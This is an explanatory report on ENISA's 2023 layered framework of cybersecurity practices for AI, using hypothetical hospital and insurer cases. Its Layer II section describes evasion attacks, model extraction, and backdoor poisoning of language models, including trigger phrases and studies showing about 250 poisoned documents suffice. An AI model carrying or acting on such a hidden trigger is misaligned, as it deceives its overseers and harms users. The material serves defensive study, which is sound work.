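# ENISA's multilayer framework of cybersecurity practices for AI and its sector studies

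## What ENISA published in June 2023, and for whom

On 7 June 2023, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) published the framework for AI good cybersecurity practices (FAICP, hereafter the framework), a guide to securing artificial intelligence systems. It groups security practices into three layers: general security of the computer systems that host AI, practices specific to AI, and practices specific to a sector such as health or energy. On the same day, ENISA released two studies, one on an AI model that helps radiologists find osteoporosis in X-rays and one on using AI to forecast demand on an electricity grid.

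The EU set up ENISA in 2004 and strengthened it through the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The agency contributes to EU cyber policy, works on certification schemes for digital products and services, and cooperates with member states. Its reports are advisory. According to the framework's legal notice, the text represents ENISA's views and is for "information purposes only", and ENISA is not responsible for how anyone uses it. A hospital that ignores the framework breaks no rule by doing so, but it may still break one of the laws the framework lists, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the NIS 2 directive, which requires essential entities to assess and reduce their security risks.

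### Why the Commission asked for it

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposal set requirements, including some for cybersecurity, for high-risk AI systems, meaning those in categories the Act singles out for binding rules. Developers were to rely on technical standards to meet those requirements. But standards take a long time to write, and in *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, Polemi and Praça (2023) expected they would most likely not be ready when the regulation entered into force. A collection of existing good practices would serve in the meantime.

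ENISA had already published two reports on the subject. The first, in 2020, mapped the assets and threats of AI. ENISA drafted it with help from a working group from EU institutions, universities and industry. The second, *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), matched security measures to attacks on machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program derives its rules from data. Polemi and Praça found that neither report fully covered the life of an AI system from first concept to decommissioning, the infrastructure around it, or its supply chain.

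The Commission wanted practices that went beyond machine learning. It asked ENISA to help identify existing practices and find out what member states required of AI security, and how their national competent authorities (the bodies that supervise cybersecurity or AI in each country) monitored and enforced those requirements. The report therefore contains both a catalogue of practices for organisations and a survey of the authorities that supervise them.

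### The four reports and their makers

ENISA presented four reports at a conference on AI cybersecurity. The accompanying press release, *Is Secure and Trusted AI Possible?*, describes each report.

- The framework. Nineta Polemi, a professor at the University of Piraeus, and Isabel Praça wrote it. Monika Adamczyk and Konstantinos Moulinos of ENISA edited it.
- The medical imaging study, ENISA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023), with the subtitle *Medical Imaging Diagnosis*. It names no authors. The editors are Adamczyk, Apostolos Malatras and Ioannis Agrafiotis, all of ENISA.
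- The electricity study, ENISA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023), with the subtitle *Forecasting Demand on Electricity Grids*. It has the same three editors and, again, no named authors.
- *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Research*, which sets out five research needs for future EU policy and funding. They include tools for penetration testing (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and standard ways to assess privacy and confidentiality.

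The research report is for people who fund and plan research, and it contains little that an organisation with a system to secure this year can act on. The other three are written for such organisations.

ENISA released its medical imaging and electricity studies on the same date as the framework, but did not build them on it. In describing its method for both studies, ENISA names its earlier reports, the GDPR and desk research as the starting points, and does not mention the three layers. The European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity* explains that ENISA published the studies and the framework together because each business domain has its own security requirements and threats, which would make the studies worked examples of the third layer. ENISA also tells readers of both studies that they must follow general security standards such as ISO 27001, because AI applications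 face ordinary threats too. The studies therefore share the framework's central idea but do not apply its structure, so any success they have is only indirect evidence for the layering.

Unlike the framework, each study starts from a scenario that ENISA constructed to be "close to reality". ENISA then identified the threats to that scenario and chose measures against them. The scenarios rest on assumptions, such as which algorithm suits the task, and ENISA asks readers to reassess these for their own case. ENISA gives privacy as much attention as security and warns that improving either can make the system perform worse.

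### The framework in outline

Polemi and Praça start from the premise that an AI system is one asset within an organisation's ICT infrastructure, meaning the buildings, networks, computers, software, data and users that its digital work depends on. They divide the AI system into data sources, data, algorithms, training models, the processes for building and testing it, and users, all of which are part of that wider infrastructure. An intruder who wants to tamper with a model will often have to get through a network or a user account first, and organisations have long had ways to protect those. Their main recommendation is therefore to treat AI security as an addition to existing security work.

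Layer I covers the basic practices for any environment that hosts, develops or supplies AI. Layer II covers practices that address the specific characteristics of AI in any sector. Layer III covers the further practices that particular sectors need. In Polemi and Praça's sequence, an organisation first carries out its basic security practices, then adds those for AI, and finally those for its sector.

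Five principles guided the design. Polemi (2023) repeated them unchanged in the conference talk *The proposed Framework for AI good Cybersecurity Practices (FAICP)*, four months after the release.

- Inclusive: the framework builds on past experience.
- Holistic: it takes in the infrastructure around an AI system as well as the system and its components.
- Expandable: its structure is general enough to take in future developments in all three layers.
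- Multi-use: it is useful whatever the reader's sector.
- International: it draws on European and international standards and recommendations.

All five principles concern what the collection should contain and how widely it should apply, not how a reader should choose from it. A framework could satisfy all five and still give a security officer a long list with no guidance on where to begin.

Polemi and Praça wrote the multilayer framework for designers, developers, integrators, manufacturers, operators, service providers, supply chain partners, auditors, legislators, policymakers, professional users and the national authorities that monitor and assess security. These readers need different information. A developer needs to know how to clean training data, a hospital that buys the finished product needs to know what to ask the seller, and an authority needs to know what evidence to demand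 from both. ENISA aims the sector studies at a somewhat narrower readership: organisations that must analyse the risks of a comparable system, AI specialists who want to build security and privacy into their designs, and security and privacy professionals.

Polemi and Praça reviewed the literature and then surveyed national authorities. They took definitions from existing standards and from a taxonomy by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service. They then reviewed EU legislation, the standards and recommendations of bodies such as ISO and the US standards institute NIST, practical tools, guidance for individual sectors, and national AI strategies. The survey had 30 questions based on the framework and the proposed AI Act, and it received ten responses. Finally, they noted where practices were still missing.

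This is a reasonable way to find out what guidance exists, which is what the Commission had asked for, but it gives no evidence that the guidance works when arranged in three layers. Polemi and Praça list no trial among their steps in which an organisation used the layers to secure a system, and they made no comparison with an organisation that had only the older standards.

### The basic terms

All these documents share a small security vocabulary, which the medical imaging study helps illustrate. In its scenario, a patient has an X-ray, the radiologist's computer sends the image to a model on a cloud server, and the model returns a probability that the bone shows osteoporosis. The radiologist uses that score to help make the diagnosis.

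| Term | Meaning | Example in the X-ray scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Something worth protecting | The library of past X-rays that radiologists have labelled as healthy or diseased |
| Threat | Something that could harm an asset, through malice, accident or events such as fire and power failure | A network administrator makes a patient database public by mistake |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that lets the harm happen | A simple password is all that protects an account with access to the cloud storage |
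| Control | A technical or organisational measure that reduces a security or privacy risk | The practice limits each account to the data its holder needs |
| Risk analysis | A study of threats, vulnerabilities and impacts that ends in a risk level for each threat to each asset | The practice ranks theft of patient files above a two-day failure of the model |
| Confidentiality | Only authorised people can see the information | No outsider can learn which patients have osteoporosis |
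| Integrity | Data and results stay accurate, and nobody tampers with them | The score that reaches the radiologist is the one the model produced |
| Availability | The system works when its users need it | The score arrives while the radiologist is examining the image |
| Evasion | Altering a model's input, often imperceptibly, so that it gives a wrong output | An intruder makes the scanner add faint noise to an image, and the model misses the disease |
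| Poisoning | Altering training data or the model itself so that the model misbehaves | A malicious radiologist puts false labels on the X-rays from which the model learns |
| Disclosure | The leaking of training data, model parameters or other information about a model | An intruder at the cloud provider copies the X-rays that trained the model |

The first five terms are connected. A threat harms an asset through a vulnerability, and a control removes the vulnerability or limits the damage. Risk analysis shows where the danger is greatest. The organisation then selects controls by weighing their cost against the risk it is willing to accept, a step that Polemi and Praça call risk management. They somewhat carelessly list vulnerability as one of the "types of threats", although they correctly define it as an existing weakness.

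Confidentiality, integrity and availability rarely matter equally. In the medical imaging study, ENISA rates each on a scale from low to critical. It rates availability low because a radiologist can read the images unaided for a few days. It rates integrity critical because a corrupted score can lead to the wrong treatment, and confidentiality critical because the files hold medical data. ENISA adds a fourth property, traceability, which is the practice's ability to establish who did what and when.

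Evasion, poisoning and disclosure are the AI-specific terms. Evasion happens while a model is in use. Poisoning usually happens earlier, during data collection or training. Disclosure can happen at any time, and in the medical imaging study ENISA uses the word broadly enough to include leaks of patient files that never trained a model. In the X-ray scenario, ENISA considers direct evasion possible only for an attacker who has already broken into a component such as the scanner. Such a break-in is an ordinary security failure, which is a reason to start with Layer I. The malicious radiologist, however, has legitimate access to the system, so a good password policy will not stop him.

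### How to judge whether the layering helps

Polemi and Praça describe their framework in two ways that are not quite compatible. In the summary, they say it offers a "step-by-step approach" that guides authorities and organisations in securing their AI. In the conclusions, they say it "categorises" the practices and standards they found, but sorting practices into categories doesn't tell a reader what to do next.

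It would be unfair to judge a catalogue as if it were a manual. Even a plain catalogue saves time for a small organisation that does not know which standards exist. But the problem that Polemi and Praça set out to solve is one of choice. Good practices, they write, lie scattered over documents about different parts of the ICT infrastructure, and organisations find it hard to determine which ones suit their own environment. If that is the problem, a solution has to help with the choosing. The question to put to each layer and each study is therefore whether it helps an organisation decide what to do, or only restates controls that already existed. Four tests make the question concrete:

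1. Does the text tell the organisation which control to apply?
2. Does it say in what order to apply the controls, or which can wait?
3. Does it say who is responsible?
4. Does it say how to check that the control works?

Suppose a hospital wants to guard its X-ray model against poisoning. The advice "ensure the integrity of training data" fails all four tests because it names a goal but no control. An instruction that passes might require a second radiologist to relabel a random sample of the new images before anyone retrains the model, and before the hospital spends money on more elaborate defences. The head of radiology would be responsible for this check, and retraining would stop if the two sets of labels disagreed on more than an agreed share of the sample. The numbers would differ between hospitals, and no agency could set them for everyone, but an agency could still say that there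 must be a sample, a threshold and a named person.

A text can also pass the tests because of the documents it cites. If Layer I refers the hospital to ISO 27002, an international standard on security controls, and the hospital finds its answer there, the framework has contributed only the reference. That reference is useful to a reader who had never heard of ISO 27002, but of very little use to a security officer who has worked with it for years.

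## The first layer: general security of the systems that host AI

Layer I fills about seven pages of the framework and contains little about AI. Polemi and Praça cover the infrastructure around a model, its risks, its possible attackers, certification and EU law, then list open problems. A hypothetical case shows how far this material helps a reader. A hospital runs an X-ray model on its own server and wants to protect it.

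### The six blocks of an infrastructure

Polemi and Praça describe any ICT infrastructure as a pyramid of six building blocks, which they take from Polemi's 2017 book on the security of ports. The last column of the table applies the blocks to the hospital.

| Block | Contents | The hospital's X-ray server |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Physical assets | The server, its room and its power supply |
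| 2. Telecom | Networks and telecom equipment | The internal network and the gateway through which staff connect from home |
| 3. IT applications and technologies | Software, including AI | The operating system, the model and the program that runs it |
| 4. Sectoral services | Digital services | The service that puts a score on the radiologist's screen |
| 5. Data and data processes | All data that the other blocks use | X-rays, patient records and scores |
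| 6. Users and procedures | People, companies, smart devices and operating procedures | Radiologists, administrators and the company that maintains the model |

Every block needs confidentiality, integrity and availability. Polemi and Praça call the first and last blocks physical and the four between them cyber layers.

The framework puts AI in the third block of its pyramid, which fits awkwardly with its own description of an AI system. That description includes data and users, which belong to the fifth and sixth blocks. A hospital that treated only the third block as "the AI" would leave out the labelled X-rays used to train the model. The pyramid still works well as a checklist for the whole infrastructure. A hospital using it would list the remote access gateway and the maintenance company, which are easy to forget when thinking only about the model. The hospital can also complete this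 step without consulting another document, unlike the steps that follow.

### From threats to risk levels

Polemi and Praça sort threats into adversarial ones, such as unauthorised access or denial of service, accidental ones, typically human error, and environmental ones, such as floods and power failures. These categories are too broad to show the hospital which threats are likely. For that, they refer readers to ENISA's annual threat report and to the Top 10 list of OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on web application security. Suppose the hospital worries most about a criminal group that exploits a known flaw in the remote access gateway, reaches the server, and copies or alters the model.

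The hospital now needs a risk level for this threat. Layer I requires one for every threat to every asset but gives no scale for measuring risk, only a table of ENISA publications on risk assessment. The table lists six works, one of them twice. The dated works run from 2009 to 2021, and several have little to do with the hospital's problem. One is about risk assessment by national governments, and another is for companies that provide trust services such as electronic signatures. The table omits ENISA's *Risk Management Standards* (2022), which came out 15 months before the framework, and a compendium of existing risk management frameworks that ENISA produced from work in 2021.

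ENISA's *Methodology for Sectoral Cybersecurity Assessments* (2021) has users rate the impact of an incident from negligible to catastrophic and its probability from highly unlikely (P1) to almost certain (P5). A matrix then combines the two ratings into a "meta-risk class" from 1 to 5.

| Impact | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Major | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
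| Moderate | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Minor | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Negligible | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The hospital rates the impact as major, because an altered model can lead to the wrong treatment, and the attack as somewhat likely (P3). Together these ratings give class 4. Seventeen of the 25 cells are class 4 or 5, so many of the hospital's risks will look about equally urgent. A major impact is class 4 at every likelihood from P1 to P4, so the score would stay the same even if the hospital patched its gateway and made the attack highly unlikely.

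ENISA made the matrix cautious because it wrote the method for groups that draft certification schemes for a whole sector. People are bad at estimating small probabilities, and across a sector even minor incidents are unacceptable if they happen often. ENISA also declined to define a risk assessment approach, assuming that each sector already had one that conformed to the ISO/IEC 27000 series. The reference in Layer I therefore leads to the ISO standards, which a security officer could consult directly.

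### From a risk level to a control

Layer I has no list of controls of its own. Polemi and Praça refer readers to ISO 27002, the SANS Top 20, a list from the University of California, Irvine, and the CIS Controls. According to the website of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), "SANS Top 20" is an old name for the CIS Controls, so these are three lists, not four. Polemi and Praça don't say which list suits which kind of organisation. They add that EU research projects have produced useful risk management tools, and refer readers to the EU's general database of research projects to find them.

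Suppose the hospital picks the CIS Controls. The 18 controls include an inventory of devices, secure configuration, access control and continuous vulnerability management. For vulnerability management, CIS asks organisations to update operating systems automatically at least once a month. Cyberday's *Perform Automated Application Patch Management*, a vendor's page that reproduces part of the list, gives the same interval for applications, which would include the program that runs the model.

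Following CIS, the hospital can set the gateway and the server to install updates automatically, at least once a month. CIS also helps organisations decide what to do first by assigning each safeguard to one or more of three groups, from organisations with basic needs to those with demanding ones. Operating system updates apply to all three groups, so no organisation should put them off. CIS also provides a way to check some of the work. For example, an organisation must have a process for fixing vulnerabilities, and it fails this safeguard if it last reviewed the process more than 30 days ago.

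The CIS list thus passes three of the four tests because it specifies which control to apply, in what order, and how to check it. The hospital must still name the person responsible. Layer I contributed only the reference to CIS at this step.

ENISA's 2021 method would have been less useful here. By default, a class 4 risk calls for "common security level" 4, which means protection against a highly skilled attacker with significant resources. But ENISA left workshops to agree on the controls for each level, and its one worked example, on logging in to mobile services, covers only levels 1, 3 and 5. A later European standard uses the same classes and levels, according to iTeh Standards' *Guidelines on a sectoral cybersecurity assessment*.

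### Attackers, certificates and laws

Polemi and Praça then list ten kinds of people who may have the means, motive and opportunity that an attack needs, from insiders and organised criminals to state-sponsored groups and "script kiddies", who use other people's tools. They also mention a list of 11 attacker types that ENISA drew up in 2021, but the footnote cites the University of California's page on controls, apparently by mistake. The intended source is probably ENISA's 2021 method, which has a chapter with a generic list of attacker types.

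This part would be more useful if it came before the choice of controls. Polemi and Praça write that knowing the attackers makes the estimate of risk more realistic. It can also change which control is needed. Patching the gateway takes away a criminal group's opportunity, but it doesn't stop an administrator who already has a password to the server. To address that threat, the hospital needs to limit what each account can do.

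Layer I includes certification under the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), which set out the principles for evaluating the security of IT products. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, describes how to carry out the evaluation. The hospital could look for certified products when it buys a server or a gateway, but according to ENISA's 2021 method, the buyer remains responsible for integrating and operating them. Polemi and Praça report that no evaluation methods yet existed on which to build certification schemes for AI products, such as the hospital's model.

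Finally, Polemi and Praça say that operators must know and comply with all EU cybersecurity legislation and policy since 2013. They single out NIS 2, the Cybersecurity Act and the GDPR, but also list the EU's defence policy, the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, national incident response teams, product safety rules and two acts that were still proposals, the Chips Act (to support the semiconductor industry) and the Cyber Resilience Act. A hospital with an X-ray server has duties under NIS 2 and the GDPR but none under the defence policy or the Chips Act. Layer I mostly explains what each instrument is for and doesn't separate operators' duties from background information. Polemi and Praça acknowledge that these legal requirements still have to be turned into technical ones.

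### The claim that no new standards are needed

Layer I ends with five "new challenges":

- Risk assessments of AI should be dynamic, and organisations should combine them with anomaly detection, meaning software that flags unusual behaviour.
- The field needs a widely accepted scale for measuring AI threats and risks, one that meets common social and ethical values.
- It needs a better taxonomy of AI attackers, including their motives, capabilities and psychological profiles.
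- A one-off evaluation of an AI product can quickly go out of date, so risk management and conformity assessment must continue throughout the product's life.
- No new standards or laws are needed, only targeted guidelines, best practices and tools for evaluating the cybersecurity and trustworthiness of AI.

The claim about standards doesn't fit the rest of the list, because a widely accepted scale and a common taxonomy are the kind of thing that standards bodies produce. The claim also conflicts with the framework's executive summary, where Polemi and Praça present their good practices as a stopgap until standards for AI are ready. In an annex, they mark seven ISO/IEC documents on AI as "under development", including one on risk management and one on management systems, although the annex also lists one of the seven as published.

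On a more charitable reading, Polemi and Praça may have meant that nobody needs standards or laws beyond those already on the way, or that general security already has all the standards it needs. The second is quite plausible, since a hospital hardly needs a new standard to patch a server. But they wrote specifically about evaluating AI, and someone who read only this page could conclude that the standards for AI were already finished.

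Later evidence also counts against the broad claim. Ordinary software has established systems for identifying, classifying and scoring vulnerabilities, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) finds that AI has no widely accepted standard for categorising its weaknesses and that existing efforts, including ENISA's, are incomplete or inconsistent. Polemi and Praça were right, however, that more guidance was needed. In June 2025, two years after the framework came out, the ENISA Advisory Group (2025) recommended that ENISA create "easily understandable content" about AI security risks and best practices. This suggests that the framework had not met the need.

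### Is Layer I only a restatement?

Layer I can be criticised for telling a competent security officer nothing new in 2023, since the standards, control lists and most of the laws already existed. Reuse is one of Polemi and Praça's design principles. They want organisations to secure the host before the model, because training a model well offers little protection if an intruder controls the server.

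Across organisations in general, attackers often get in through ordinary weaknesses. ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups* summarises an analysis of 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025, in which attackers reused familiar tools and techniques and exploited vulnerabilities. ITPro's *Foreign states ramp up cyber attacks on EU with AI-driven phishing* quotes a security executive who, citing ENISA, puts vulnerability exploitation at 21.3% of attacks. CERT-EU, the security service of the EU institutions, found that edge devices such as firewalls and remote access gateways were the highest-impact entry points in 2025.

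None of these figures separates AI systems from other targets, so they are indirect evidence. The hospital's server sits behind the same kind of gateway as any other server, and the presence of a model would be unlikely to deter attackers. But the figures don't show what share of successful attacks on AI systems began with an unpatched device. Better numbers will be hard to get while organisations record incidents inconsistently. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, found that there were no practical standards for reporting and collecting AI security incidents.

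Ordinary security is also limited in what it can do after a break-in. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), established incident response practices already fit data leaks and privacy breaches, but largely don't fit model theft, manipulated inputs or attacks on a model's integrity. Organisations lack clear ways to detect these attacks, attribute them or repair the damage. Hospital staff can follow an existing plan if the criminals copy patient files from the hospital's server, but they may not notice if the criminals alter the model, and may not know how to establish which scores were wrong.

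So Polemi and Praça are probably right that an organisation should start with ordinary security, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. If most attackers use ordinary weaknesses, a reader needs to know which of the many ordinary controls to apply first, and Layer I doesn't help with that. CERT-EU's one-sentence advice to patch edge devices first gives the hospital both a control and a priority. Layer I is useful mainly to AI developers who have never worked in security and need to learn which standards exist.

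### What frontier AI changes

ENISA (2026) returned to general security in *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, which considers how attackers can use frontier models, the most advanced AI models, against any organisation, whether or not it uses AI itself. ENISA reports that the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it has shrunk from years to months, and now potentially to hours or minutes. Citing industry research, it says that attackers can exploit a new vulnerability within 15 minutes of its disclosure and that the median time from first access to data theft is 72 minutes. ENISA took these figures from the trade press, so the exact numbers call for some caution, but the trend towards faster attacks is clear.

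Models speed up attacks. They find flaws with little effort, combine several minor ones into a working attack, and can run a whole campaign from reconnaissance to data theft. One industry representative told ENISA that their organisation went from about 80 catalogued vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 per day once it used frontier AI tools. Even a patch can help attackers, who compare the old and new code to see what the developers fixed.

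ENISA concludes that the fundamentals of security stay the same but organisations must carry them out much faster. This supports the premise of Layer I but makes some of the documents that layer cites look dated. A hospital that updates its gateway once a month satisfies the CIS safeguard, yet a patch released the day after an update could wait four weeks. ENISA also says that committees that approve each change are too slow, and that critical service providers may have to let software install patches without waiting for approval. An automatic update could break something, however. ENISA expects small organisations to have more trouble with faster patching than large ones because they lack staff and skills.

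Automatic patching seems like a good choice for the X-ray server. The radiologists can read X-rays without the model for a while, so an outage after a bad update is much less serious than an intruder who alters the scores. The hospital should still check that updates haven't changed the scores, which it could do by running the model on a fixed set of X-rays after each update and comparing the results with earlier ones.

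When there are too many patches to install at once, ENISA suggests ranking vulnerabilities with tools such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each one. This provides some of the prioritisation that Layer I lacks. But the ranking is less reliable than it used to be because attackers can now chain low-risk flaws together, as ENISA also warns.

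Patching can't stop every attack, because an attacker may have an exploit before a patch exists, or may arrive inside a trusted software update or an open-source component. ENISA therefore advises organisations to assume intruders are already inside and aim to detect and respond to them in under ten minutes. Collecting logs is not enough, and ENISA cites research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that in 75% of breaches the logs should have revealed the intruder, but the signals were scattered across different tools and nobody acted on them.

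Layer I mentions anomaly detection only as one of its new challenges and sets no target for its speed. The median time from entry to theft is 72 minutes, so an administrator who reads the logs every morning will usually be too late. ENISA wants people to stay involved in incident response, but few hospitals can have a security analyst watch one server all night. Since a night without the model does little harm, the hospital could let its monitoring software disconnect the server after a serious alarm and have a person decide in the morning whether to reconnect it.

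## The second layer: threats and controls specific to AI

Polemi and Praça begin Layer II by assuming that the AI system already runs on trusted infrastructure. They then cover attacks on the model itself through its training data, inputs and answers.

A hypothetical insurer trains a model on past claims, which a contractor has labelled honest or fraudulent, and the model gives each new claim a fraud score. Someone could get a false claim paid without breaking into a server, either by wording the claim so that the model misses the fraud or by paying the contractor to mislabel old claims.

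### The life cycle and the six asset classes

Polemi and Praça take their AI life cycle and list of assets from ENISA's 2020 threat landscape. ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) divides the machine learning life cycle into ten steps: data collection, cleaning, preprocessing, model design, training, testing, optimisation, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Different threats arise at different steps. ENISA places evasion only at the last step, when the model is in use, but poisoning at eight of the ten.

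| Asset class | Contents | The insurer's fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Raw, public, training and test data | Past claims and their labels |
| Models | Algorithms, trained models and their parameters | The fraud model and its settings |
| Artefacts | Data governance policies, descriptive statistics, model frameworks | The rules on which claims the insurer may use for training |
| Actors | Data owners, data scientists, engineers, model providers | The contractor who labels the claims |
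| Processes | Data collection, preprocessing, training, tuning | The monthly retraining |
| Environment and tools | Algorithm libraries, machine-learning platforms | The open-source library that runs the model |

This list suits a model better than the Layer I pyramid does, since the pyramid puts AI in a single block. An insurer that works through the list will notice the contractor and the retraining, both of which an attacker could exploit.

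The framework's stated aim is to go beyond machine learning, but its life cycle is narrower. Polemi and Praça describe seven branches of AI, including expert systems that apply if–then rules. But they consider a single life cycle for all seven too ambitious, and their five AI-specific threats all concern machine learning. They justify this focus by arguing that machine learning poses the main security challenges, because people often cannot see how a model reaches its results.

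### Evasion

To evade the model, a fraudster might submit several versions of a claim, moving a date or splitting an invoice, until one gets through.

Polemi and Praça name three controls. First, the insurer can detect altered inputs, for example with a small additional network that examines each claim before the model scores it. Second, it can use adversarial training, in which it creates altered claims, labels them correctly and adds them to the training data. Third, it can choose a model that is less easily fooled by attacks developed on other models. This helps against a fraudster who cannot study the insurer's model and instead builds a similar one, finds a change that fools it and hopes the same change fools the insurer's. Such changes carry over more easily between some families of algorithm than others.

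These controls make evasion harder but don't prevent it. In 2021, ENISA warned that attackers who adapt to a control may get around it, and that nobody evaluated such controls in a standard way. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) describes most evasion defences as caught in an arms race. Adversarial training works best against the kinds of alteration the insurer thought of. A detector also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 honest claims a day, someone has to check those 100 claims. *AI Security Priorities* found that detection was still an open problem in 2026.

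### Poisoning and the size of the training set

An attacker who poisons a model may want to make it worse in general or to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the researchers built such an attack by adding a white square of three by three pixels to the corner of some training images and giving all of those images the same false label. The model is meant to associate the square with that label, whatever else is in the picture. In the insurer's case, the trigger could be an odd phrase in the description of the damage.

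To protect against poisoning, Polemi and Praça recommend that the insurer clean suspicious samples out of the training data, enlarge the training set "as much as possible", assess how exposed its model is, and keep its components secure over time. Exposure matters because attackers can study a model design that many organisations share.

The advice to enlarge the training set needs a qualification that Polemi and Praça left out. More data dilutes attacks meant to lower the model's performance, but in 2021 ENISA considered it less suited to stopping a backdoor. Later research strongly supports this distinction.

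In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data, each containing ordinary text followed by a trigger and gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

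The number of poisoned examples required varies with the attack. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs meant to teach a model to make hidden calls to outside tools. With fewer than 750 poisoned examples, the model never learned the backdoor, even when they made up almost half of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Clean data also helped the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

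*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a partial explanation based on a very simple mathematical model. If π is the poisoned share of the data, the trigger strength needed grows as π^(−1/2) in a system that cannot learn new features, but only as π^(−1/4) in a system that learns its own, because it develops a detector for the trigger. If the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger in the first system but only 10 times stronger in the second. The model explains why diluting poisoned data with clean data gives weak protection, but not why Souly and colleagues found that the share had almost no effect, because the share still matters in the model.

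Suppose that, in the insurer's case, 250 mislabelled claims with the trigger phrase are enough to plant a backdoor and 100 are not. These thresholds come from the language-model experiments and would differ for a real fraud model.

| Situation | Claims in the training set | Bad claims | Share | Does the backdoor work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor plants 250 bad claims | 100,000 | 250 | 0.25% | Yes |
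| The insurer then adds 900,000 clean claims from its archive | 1,000,000 | 250 | 0.025% | Yes |
| A more cautious contractor plants one bad claim per 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | No |
| The cautious contractor labels 900,000 more claims at the same rate | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Yes |
| The insurer finds and removes 150 of the original 250 bad claims | 99,850 | 100 | 0.1% | No |

Adding clean data doesn't remove the backdoor, and adding data from the same contractor makes a failed attack succeed. ENISA suggests enlarging the set through data augmentation, which carries a similar risk. It creates altered copies of existing samples, and copies of a bad claim may also contain the trigger.

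Enlarging the training set does help if the contractor only wants to make the model less accurate. Five thousand random wrong labels are 5% of 100,000 claims but 0.5% of a million, so the model learns mostly from correct labels.

Cleaning is more promising against a backdoor, because the insurer only has to find enough bad claims to bring the number below the threshold. But the bad claims are hard to find. RONI, one of the techniques ENISA listed, rejects samples that lower the model's accuracy, and a good backdoor doesn't lower accuracy on ordinary claims. Manual checks get harder as the set grows. A random sample of 1,000 claims would contain two or three of the 250 bad ones in a set of 100,000, but most likely none in a set of a million.

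Newer defences try to separate the bad samples automatically. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes a family of methods that split the data into poisoned and benign parts and train only on the benign part. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the researchers attach an extra branch to the network that absorbs the backdoor so that the main network doesn't learn it. This branch works better when more of the data is poisoned. The researchers still found it highly effective at a poisoning rate of 1%, which they call "extremely low". That rate is about 6,000 times the share Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor their largest models. The two teams attacked different kinds of model, so the defence might still work at such low rates, but a test at 1% doesn't show that it would.

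The 250-document result has limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the backdoor produced gibberish and did not steal data, and that the models were much smaller than the most advanced ones. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

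### Disclosure, components and failure

Polemi and Praça recommend access control and federated learning to protect against disclosure. Access control limits who can reach the training data and the model. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each trains it on its own servers and passes on only what the model has learned. Five insurers, for example, could build a fraud-detection model together without showing one another their customers' claims.

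Neither control deals well with an attacker who only queries the model. In 2021, ENISA treated this as a separate threat called "oracle". The attacker sends chosen inputs and uses the outputs to copy the model or work out whether a certain person's record was in the training data. An insurance broker with a legitimate account could do this. ENISA proposed giving users less information, such as a yes or no instead of an exact probability, and using differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can influence the results. It warned that differential privacy can greatly reduce a model's performance, and that attackers often need very little information. Layer II omits this threat and these two controls.

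Federated learning also makes poisoning harder to find. The insurers cannot inspect one another's claims, so each has to trust that the others have cleaned theirs.

The threat to components comes from weaknesses in the software around the model, such as an open-source library. Polemi and Praça recommend including these components in the organisation's existing protection policies, security operations and asset inventory, and evaluating the security of libraries. These are mostly Layer I controls applied to AI software. They work less well when the component is a trained model the insurer has downloaded. A programmer can review a library's code, but such a review would not find a backdoor like the one in *SilentCall*, which lies in the model's parameters.

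The controls for failure or malfunction don't match the threat. Polemi and Praça describe an application that stops working because of a bad input or an unhandled error, but they recommend reducing the algorithm's bias, testing whether it suits its environment, and making its decisions explainable. Reducing bias won't keep the insurer's model from crashing when someone uploads a damaged file. An appropriate control, which ENISA already had in 2021, is to check the format and content of all data before the model uses it.

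Explainability can also make evasion harder to prevent. ENISA noted in 2021 that if people can easily understand a model's decisions, attackers may find it easier to construct inputs that fool it. An insurer that tells customers exactly which details raised their score helps honest customers correct mistakes, but also helps fraudsters. Polemi and Praça recommend explainability without mentioning this trade-off.

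### What became of the 2021 control list

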